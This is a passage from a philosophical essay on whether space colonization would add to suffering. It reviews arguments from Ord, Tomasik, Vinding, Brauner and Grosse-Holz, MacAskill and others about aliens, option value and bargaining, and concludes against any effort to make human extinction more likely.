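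Finally, some negative utilitarians accept that happiness can outweigh suffering but give suffering extra weight. Ord doubts that an exchange rate between the two is coherent, because there is no natural unit for measuring both. In a short video, Benthamite proposes using a fixed number of elementary particles as the unit, and comparing the happiest brain they could form with the one that would suffer most. This suits a debate about how to use the matter in the universe, but the choice of unit is still a convention.

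Ord thinks the only workable way to measure happiness and suffering is by how much they contribute to a person's own well-being. On that measure, giving suffering extra weight means opposing some choices that benefit everyone. If each person would gladly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, anyone who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness would have to oppose the trade. Ord considers this the main argument against all forms of negative utilitarianism, since people make such trades whenever they go to the gym or run for a bus.

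This argument is strong for trade-offs within one life, but colonization mostly involves trade-offs between lives. Mogensen's threshold avoids the problem because it applies to how well a whole life goes, after counting the trade-offs within it. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, also stressed trade-offs between people. He wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and especially "not one man's pain by another ...".

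Ord suspects that concern for the worst off explains much of the view's appeal. To test this, he asks whether you would rather relieve a very fortunate person's minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Choosing the wretched person suggests that you care about how badly off people are, rather than about suffering as such. Many people may well think this way, but they would still have reason to care a great deal about 10²⁴ tortured lives.

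Ord's essay has drawn several replies. Knutsson (2016) objects that it makes strong claims without enough caveats or references to published work that challenges them. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding accuses Ord of misrepresenting both negative utilitarianism and Popper.

### More beings, more suffering

Gottlieb accepts that colonization would increase suffering but considers this trivial, because almost every life contains some suffering and more lives will therefore mean more of it. He would call the result a suffering catastrophe only if lives were, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been, for instance if aliens enslaved humanity and kept everyone in near-constant agony.

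Gottlieb discusses a milder case from the writer Marko Kovic, in which ten billion people live on Earth much as people do today. Two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt at terraforming, and half a million on Mars suffer from bone disease and radiation damage. Gottlieb thinks that if the colonists' lives are still worth living, most reasonable moral theories would rank this future above one without the colonies.

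Gottlieb is right that a larger total of suffering is not enough to make a future bad. Few people would oppose a growing population of happy children because it meant more scraped knees. Vinding could agree, since he defines suffering as a state that feels bad overall, which excludes a brief pain within a good experience. But Gottlieb's standard is how lives go on the whole, and in Vinding's population they go extremely well, so the torture of 10²⁴ people would not count as a catastrophe. Gottlieb also makes an exception for people with what he considers an implausibly high exchange rate, so his objection gives them no reason to lower it.

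### What future agents would want

The expected ratio of happiness to suffering depends on what the most powerful beings in space would care about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), began by modeling a future in which today's mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread to other planets. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human gets a millionth of the weight under the first method and a thousandth under the second, so the second method lets the vast numbers of small wild animals change the result.

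Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about preferences. Future agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we consider neutral, or exactly what we consider bad. Because there are so many possible goals, agents who differ from us are much more likely to want something neutral than the precise opposite of what we want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect agents to deliberately create happiness far more often than suffering.

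Suffering could still be a side effect, for example in digital minds built to work. But a mind designed for happiness should produce much more happiness per unit of energy than a badly treated worker produces suffering. Suppose a civilization uses 1% of its energy to run blissful minds and the rest to run suffering workers, and bliss is 1,000 times as efficient. The ratio of happiness to suffering would be about 10 to 1. If it used only 0.1% for blissful minds, the ratio would be about 1 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that colonization would have negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to avoiding bad things.

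Gottlieb is optimistic for a similar reason. He thinks much suffering is a side effect of people getting what they want in the most efficient way. Factory farms, for example, hurt chickens in the course of producing meat, and if cultured meat became cheaper and tasted as good, the demand for these farms could disappear. Space colonists would have a further incentive to develop it, because raising livestock off Earth would be impractical. But the search for efficiency also produced factory farming. Someone in 1920 who correctly predicted a century of progress in human rights could easily have failed to foresee factory farming, and we may be equally bad at predicting which minds people will exploit for efficiency in space.

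In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. He also expects future people to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. He therefore suspects that trying to achieve a very good future is generally more important than reducing s-risks. He is far from certain, however, and allows that reducing s-risks might be the top priority under some values.

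Another of MacAskill's claims makes the expected ratio look worse. He thinks a truly great future is a narrow target, and that if humanity survives, we should expect less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. That shortfall need not involve any added suffering, and a future with a tenth of the possible value could still be wonderful. But if a civilization created less happiness than it could have while still using suffering workers, the ratio would fall. In the example above, losing 90% of the bliss would reduce the ratio from 10 to 1, which is below the bottom of MacAskill's range of weights.

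Even future agents who shared our values might not be safe. The civilizations that spread furthest will tend to be those whose members favor growth and new life, so they may accept some extreme suffering for the sake of these goals. Many people also think a good life needs several things at once, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, whereas intense pain is bad by itself. If they are right, minds engineered for simple bliss would be worth much less than the calculation assumes, and more valuable minds would be harder to create.

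*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists six arguments that human expansion would be good, six that it would be bad, and others that could point either way. Some of the opposing arguments use the same evidence. For example, factory farming can be seen as an accident, given what consumers want, which suggests that people mostly mean well, or as a choice, since people could end it and have not.

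Whether beings who can suffer will also be able to protect themselves is especially important. There is reason for optimism if they can leave bad situations, or if designers can build workers that do not suffer. But many future minds may be small, strange and politically powerless, with nothing to offer in exchange for better treatment, in which case cooperation among powerful agents would do little for them.

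Anthis scored the arguments and combined his own and other people's estimates in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varied across methods of combining scores, not the probabilities of good and bad futures. He warns readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates. He does not think the expected value of human expansion is highly positive, even though he weighs a unit of good and a unit of bad equally and gives full value to creating happy beings.

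## What would happen if humanity stayed on Earth

Whether expansion would increase suffering depends on what would happen otherwise. If humanity stays on Earth, aliens or a later species from Earth might colonize space instead. Space may also already contain suffering that human settlers could relieve.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that if humanity stayed on Earth, it would keep reducing the number of wild animals by taking over their habitat, and they think it might eventually learn to improve the animals' lives. If most wild animals have bad lives, both changes would reduce suffering. If humanity died out instead, wild animals would go on suffering, as Ćirković points out in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Another species might also develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left.

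### Humans or aliens

Ćirković objects that Torres ignores aliens. He argues that people who worry about astronomical suffering should not want to leave space to aliens, because nobody can guarantee that they would cause less suffering than humans. But aliens also might not cause more, and they might never come.

Tomasik handles both uncertainties with a simple calculation. Let *P* be the probability that aliens would colonize our region of the universe if humanity did not. Suppose alien colonization scores −1, and colonization guided by humane values causes half as much suffering and scores −0.5. If humane people were certain to stay in charge, colonizing space would score −0.5 and staying on Earth would have an expected score of −*P*, so colonizing would be better if *P* were above 0.5.

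However, humane people might lose control to a rogue AI or to competitors who care only about expanding. Tomasik scores the resulting colonization at −1, the same as colonization by aliens. With an even chance of losing control, colonizing scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75, so it is better than staying only if *P* is above 0.75. He suspects that an even chance is too optimistic, given how many times the dominant powers on Earth have changed. If the chance of losing control were 80%, *P* would have to be above 0.9.

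Aliens might lose control of their AI too. Let *H* be the score for colonization by a rogue AI, and suppose humans and aliens each have an even chance of losing control to one. Going now scores 0.5*H* − 0.25, and staying home scores *P* × (0.5*H* − 0.5). Going is better if

*P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1).

The threshold is 0.5 if a rogue AI would cause no suffering (*H* = 0), 0.75 if *H* = −1, and about 0.95 if *H* = −10. It rises because human compassion makes less difference to the total when rogue AI would be worse. By going first, humanity would then mostly replace a possible disaster with one it had made more likely.

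Tomasik also assumes that human colonizers would keep aliens out and that aliens would otherwise do damage on the same scale, but neither is certain. He worries that adding another competitor for the same region could itself be dangerous. Aliens who arrived much later would have less time and, because the universe is expanding, fewer galaxies within reach. If this reduced their potential harm from −1 to −0.75, colonizing space would be no better than staying on Earth in the version with a threshold of 0.75, even if aliens were certain to come.

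The most doubtful assumption may be that humans would cause less suffering than other colonizers. Tomasik thinks it plausible that we are more compassionate than the average civilization, partly because we seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth. But he notes that parental care and trade, which probably helped make us so, might be common among technological species. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should prefer human colonizers because our considered values probably depend in part on human culture and human brains. That is a reason to expect human colonizers to want what we want, which may include a great many new minds, but it does not show that fewer of those minds would suffer.

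Human colonization might even be worse than alien colonization. Post-humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, and Tomasik thinks these would be more likely than alien simulations to suffer in ways we care about. If humane colonization scored −1.2 and every other kind scored −1, then with an even chance of losing control, going would score −1.1. Staying on Earth would be better even if aliens were certain to colonize space, since that would score −1. Part of this worry may reflect that we more easily recognize suffering like our own. An alien mind's agony would be just as bad, so the argument works only if human-like minds would suffer more.

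### Whether aliens would come, and what they would want

Tomasik found it hard to defend a probability above 75% that aliens would colonize our region, given how little we know about why we haven't seen any. Some later work suggests a higher figure. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and colleagues, notes that many stars will shine for trillions of years, so most opportunities for intelligent life to evolve seem to lie in the future. If expanding civilizations fill the universe before most of those opportunities arise, later species never get the chance to evolve, and it is less surprising that we exist so early. But if intelligent life almost never evolves, there may be no aliens close enough to take our place.

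Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) lists six models, published between 2018 and 2022, of how common space-faring civilizations are. Riché estimates that if humanity stayed on Earth, other civilizations would take over at least 84% of the resources it left unused. This estimate relies on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for. A large universe may contain exact copies of us who make the same choices we do, and there would be more copies if civilizations were common. Someone who takes the copies' choices into account will therefore give more weight to the possibility that civilizations are common.

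If harm is proportional to resources, this share can be used as *P* in Tomasik's formula. A value of 0.84 would favor colonizing space if the threshold is 0.75 but not if it is 0.95. If humans and aliens would cause equal suffering per unit of resources, colonization would still add the suffering from the remaining 16%. Riché considers the hypothesis that little value would be lost if humanity never spread through space. If so, preventing extinction by nuclear war or engineered germs would matter much less for the far future.

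Tomasik suggests that if aliens reason somewhat as we do, our staying home makes it slightly more likely that they stay home too. This could be another reason to stay, though he thinks the effect is probably weak.

Competition might make human and alien colonizers more alike. Suppose two groups send ships at a tenth of the speed of light between stars ten light-years apart, so each trip takes 100 years. The careful group spends another 100 years at each stop making sure that its machines do not suffer, while the careless group leaves after 50. The careless group would then advance ten light-years every 150 years instead of every 200 and, with open space in every direction, reach about 2.4 times as much volume in the same time. If races like this decide who gets most of the universe, the winners may care little about suffering, whatever species they descend from.

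Less cautious settlers could have only a small advantage over compassionate ones. The compassionate ones might expand first and act on their other values later, and if ships travel at nearly the speed of light and stop only briefly, they would fall only slightly behind by being cautious. But settlers can't put off every precaution. If the machines that build their ships and plan their routes can suffer, the harm happens during the expansion.

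### Rescue missions

The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for the idea of sending probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. This is a problem for Vinding because if we should help wild animals on Earth, we seem to have even more reason to help those on every planet within reach. Alien civilizations may also have wars and farms, or may have lost control to machines that keep enormous numbers of minds in misery. Any disaster that humans caused might then be tiny compared with the suffering they could end.

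However much suffering the universe already contains, colonization would make things worse if it added more than it relieved. If the universe contained a million units of suffering, and colonization relieved 10 and added 50, the total would rise by 40. The victims in the worst places would be the hardest to help, since a civilization powerful enough to run vast numbers of suffering minds could probably fight off anyone who tried to intervene.

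Tomasik likes Pearce's idea but doubts that it would reduce overall suffering. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want us to leave alien habitats alone, and other people might refuse to pay for missions that brought back no resources. There may be appreciably more planets that could support life than planets that already have it, and settlers might turn almost any planet into computers. Capsules of microbes would also be easier to send than probes able to rescue animals. Even if rescues succeeded, suffering in star-powered computers might outweigh the suffering they prevented.

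Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, mainly because of discoveries nobody can yet foresee. With more knowledge, people might learn to reduce forms of suffering we don't currently recognize, perhaps even in basic physical processes. Tomasik gives roughly a 10% chance that he would come to see suffering this widely after enough thought. He considers this one of the few discoveries that might mostly reduce suffering, because people could re-engineer such processes without giving up much they valued.

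Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that future agents could well relieve more suffering than they cause. But they assume that these agents would devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse after reflection as to opposite goals. The result reverses if the ratio is 10 to 1. The higher ratio is hard to defend from a suffering-focused point of view, because many people who sincerely wanted to help alien life might do so by creating more of it.

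### Settlements as insurance

Many supporters of colonization want settlements as protection against extinction. Gottlieb bases his version of the argument on "catastrophe independent pockets" of humanity, settlements far enough apart that a disaster in one need not reach the others. If three settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out during some period, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%.

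Some dangers would threaten every settlement at once. Gottlieb accepts that an unaligned AI able to devastate Earth would probably reach the colonies too. If there were a 5% chance of this, no number of settlements could reduce the total risk below 5%. Settlements would protect better against asteroids, but Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an extinction-level impact is only about one in a million per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next century at one in six. Ćirković is right that staying on one planet forever would eventually be fatal, but natural disasters give us little reason to hurry.

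Settlements might also cost too much for the protection they offer. Gottlieb replies that launches are getting cheaper. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost $54,500 on NASA's space shuttle, and SpaceX's ambitious target for its Starship rocket is $10. Space projects may also attract money that nobody would have spent on other ways of reducing risk. He adds that the argument doesn't require us to start now. If pressed, he says we should colonize space, though he isn't especially confident.

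Whether a settlement is worth having as insurance against extinction depends on the future it protects. If survival led to large-scale colonization that added *S* units of expected suffering, a settlement that made survival one percentage point more likely would add 0.01*S*. The settlement itself might be small and harmless, with most of the suffering coming from the later colonization it made more likely.

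### Leaving the decision to later generations

People who are unsure about colonization may still want humanity to survive so that it can decide later. In Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that the final decision can wait for future generations, who will understand space colonization better, and that a global catastrophe could deny them the choice. He accepts that space colonies could be so miserable that it would be better to stay on Earth, but thinks colonization seems worth a try because most human lives have been better than death. The quality of human lives is weak evidence about the lives of farmed animals or digital minds.

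Option value is a reason to survive, but not to expand soon. People who stay on Earth can still leave later, whereas self-replicating probes would be hard to recall once they had spread among the stars. Anyone who wants to keep both options open should therefore be cautious about irreversible launches, even if they don't accept Torres's reasons for delay.

Tomasik objects that later generations may choose badly. He expects that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He thinks people usually want to promote life and consciousness rather than limit them, so knowing more would not necessarily make them stop.

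Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who favor reducing extinction risk, concede that there is little option value in leaving future people to decide whether to colonize space. To refrain for the sake of preventing suffering, those people would need good values and an accurate idea of what colonization would be like. They would also have to put morality ahead of economic gain and coordinate so well that no group set out on its own. People who managed all this would probably colonize space fairly humanely anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not choose to stay on Earth.

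For example, suppose careful people control half of all possible futures and would cause 2 units of suffering by colonizing space, while indifferent agents control the other half and would cause 100. Expected suffering is 51 units, and it would fall only to 50 if the careful people always chose to stay on Earth. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, option value was 0.07.

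### What Tomasik and Vinding recommend

Despite his forecast, Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering not to fight colonization. He thinks somebody will keep developing the technology, and that only extreme measures could prevent this. The people who develop it will eventually hold most of the world's power, and they will tend to want to go into space. He would let them go in return for stronger safeguards against suffering, such as agreements not to spread wildlife or run simulations whose inhabitants suffer.

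Bargaining for a compromise could reduce expected suffering more than opposing space colonization outright. For example, if opposition had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering colonization would cause, and bargaining had a 30% chance of preventing a fifth of it, bargaining would prevent six times as much in expectation. Bargaining would also help if Tomasik's forecast is wrong and colonization turns out to reduce suffering.

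Tomasik compares the conflict over colonization to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. If two donors give equal amounts to campaigns for and against colonization, their donations may cancel out, when they could have funded safety measures that both wanted. Groups with different values face such choices repeatedly. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the most successful strategies were never the first to act selfishly. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should start by cooperating and temporarily stop if colonizers ignore their concerns.

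The comparison is weaker if one side has much less power. Players in a repeated game cooperate partly because they can punish each other later, and a small group of ethicists has few ways to punish a spacefaring industry. Settlers a thousand years from now may also not honor promises made today. But confrontation would cost the group allies without making it any stronger. Tomasik fears that hostile tactics could make "suffering reducers" a despised label, even though nearly everyone wants to prevent suffering.

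Vinding gives another reason not to oppose colonization dogmatically. If it is unavoidable, he wants the settlers to be people who care about suffering. Persuading them to stay home could leave space colonization to people who care less, which he thinks might be astronomically bad. Compassionate settlers face a similar calculation to Tomasik's, but with other humans in place of aliens, and other humans may be much more likely than aliens to colonize space if they don't.

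None of this justifies trying to make human extinction more likely, even for someone who thinks extinction would reduce expected suffering. Trying to cause extinction is very different from declining to spend money on preventing it. It would betray the cooperation Tomasik recommends and discredit concern for suffering. It could also increase suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that wars and pandemics are far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than to kill everyone. The survivors might have crueler values, or race one another to build AI with little regard for safety, and their descendants could still colonize space.
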